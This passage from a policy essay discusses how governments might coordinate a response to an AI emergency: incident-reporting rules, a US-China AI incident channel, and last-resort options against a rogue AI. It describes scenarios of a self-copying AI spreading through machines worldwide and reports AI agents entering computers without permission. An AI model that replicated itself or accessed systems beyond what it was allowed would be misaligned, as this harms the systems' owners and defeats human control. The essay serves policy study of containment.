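Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to adopt frontier safety policies like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, have published a voluntary framework of this kind. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release.

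These proposals mostly concern the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, but compute owners in an emergency would need the equivalent of a fire escape. Still, Chinese, European and American rules increasingly name the same dangers, including loss of control and AI-driven cyberattacks, which should make it easier to agree on a trigger.

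Reporting deadlines are harder to combine. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and New York's new law gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies report to their own regulators under both, so a foreign government might learn of an incident even later.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

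The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

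In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give owners more time to act but could also lead to frequent calls.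 Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the two sides waited for the serious harm Chan describes, a self-copying system might spread widely before anyone called.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Both would probably also need technical staff for the channel. Without these preparations, the official who answers a call might have no useful information to give. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries also need to be talking regularly before a crisis happens.

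Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main publicly reported result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

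VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

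Neither the channel nor the military understanding would require a government to stop any machines. But the channel could help prevent the most dangerous mistake in RAND's exercise. If Beijing called within hours to report the same attack on its own systems, Washington would have some reason to doubt that China was behind it. A guilty government could make the same call, so the evidence would be stronger if China also shared technical traces.

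### Three last resorts

If another state refuses to help or does not answer, a government might consider acting without that state's consent. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three methods that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide. He considers them only for the most extreme case, in which an AI system is spreading around the globe and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

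**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse from one explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless, metal-sided building cuts the pulse's field strength by 90%, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The attack could therefore cripple the power grid but leave many AI chips intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

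**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest backbone networks could stop announcing the routes that other networks use to send traffic. Nearly all of them would have to do this at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- Operators could shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numeric addresses directly.
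- Crews could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but much of it could take other routes.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI system, because copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached. The shutdown would also disrupt hospitals and banks, and responders would have to coordinate the cleanup without the internet. If the system needed six hours to set itself up on new machines, shutting down the root servers would take effect about 18 hours too late.

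Vermeer describes two kinds of **specialised AI**. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two methods, although they were highly speculative when he wrote. Defenders could give a hunter/killer AI entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to find machines wherever it can.

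Such tools need advanced hacking ability, which is much less speculative now that AI agents have broken into several companies. Keeping control is still a problem, and a tool designed to spread through other people's computers would be harder to supervise than agents in a security test. It would also have to enter foreign networks without permission, and their owners could easily mistake it for a second attack.

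### Threatening sabotage

Threatening to use these methods might persuade a state to cooperate before anyone has to use them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that rival states can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their main concern was a state's bid for dominance through AI, but a government could make the same threat against a state that refused to shut down a dangerous system.

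In the earlier example where efforts add up, an owner saves 0.8c by staying online. If that owner would lose 10c to sabotage, it should shut down once it thinks sabotage is more than 8% likely. A threat therefore does not have to be very credible to work on an owner who weighs it calmly.

Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues doubted in 2025 that this kind of deterrence would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A state can hide a training run more easily than a missile launch, and a threat of sabotage gives it a reason to do so. In an emergency, the state making the threat might not be able to tell a refusal from a slow response. Participants in RAND's exercise said a Chinese cyberattack would be an act of war, and Beijing might view American sabotage the same way. A threat would also have no effect on someone who does not know their computer is running a dangerous model.

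*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, without relying on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down. This would not stop a dangerous system abroad, but the United States could start without anyone else's consent.

### Whether bad alternatives help agreement

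Vermeer concludes that governments would have to rely on fast action coordinated with partners, which they would need to plan before a crisis. The weakness of the last resorts should make them more willing to coordinate, because owners need less trust in each other when a disaster would harm them more. Suppose a reliable last resort halved each owner's loss from a disaster, from 10c to 5c. In an emergency where all must act, an owner would then shut down only if it were more than 20% sure that the others would too, instead of 10%.

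But this helps only if both sides fear the same disaster. A government that takes the danger less seriously can demand concessions, such as looser export controls, from one that is more worried and has no good alternative. The talks in 2024 suggest this is an obstacle, although the alarm over Mythos may have brought the two governments' views closer.

The case for agreement also depends on what the agreement requires. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous AI advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. This could prevent some emergencies, but states would have to give up much of what they are competing for.

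A narrower agreement could require each government to isolate particular machines on its territory when the other supplies evidence that its experts can check. A false alarm would cost a few owners some hours of revenue, which is a much smaller concession than a halt to development. Neither agreement would remove copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded, so governments that signed would still need faster security fixes and backups for critical infrastructure.
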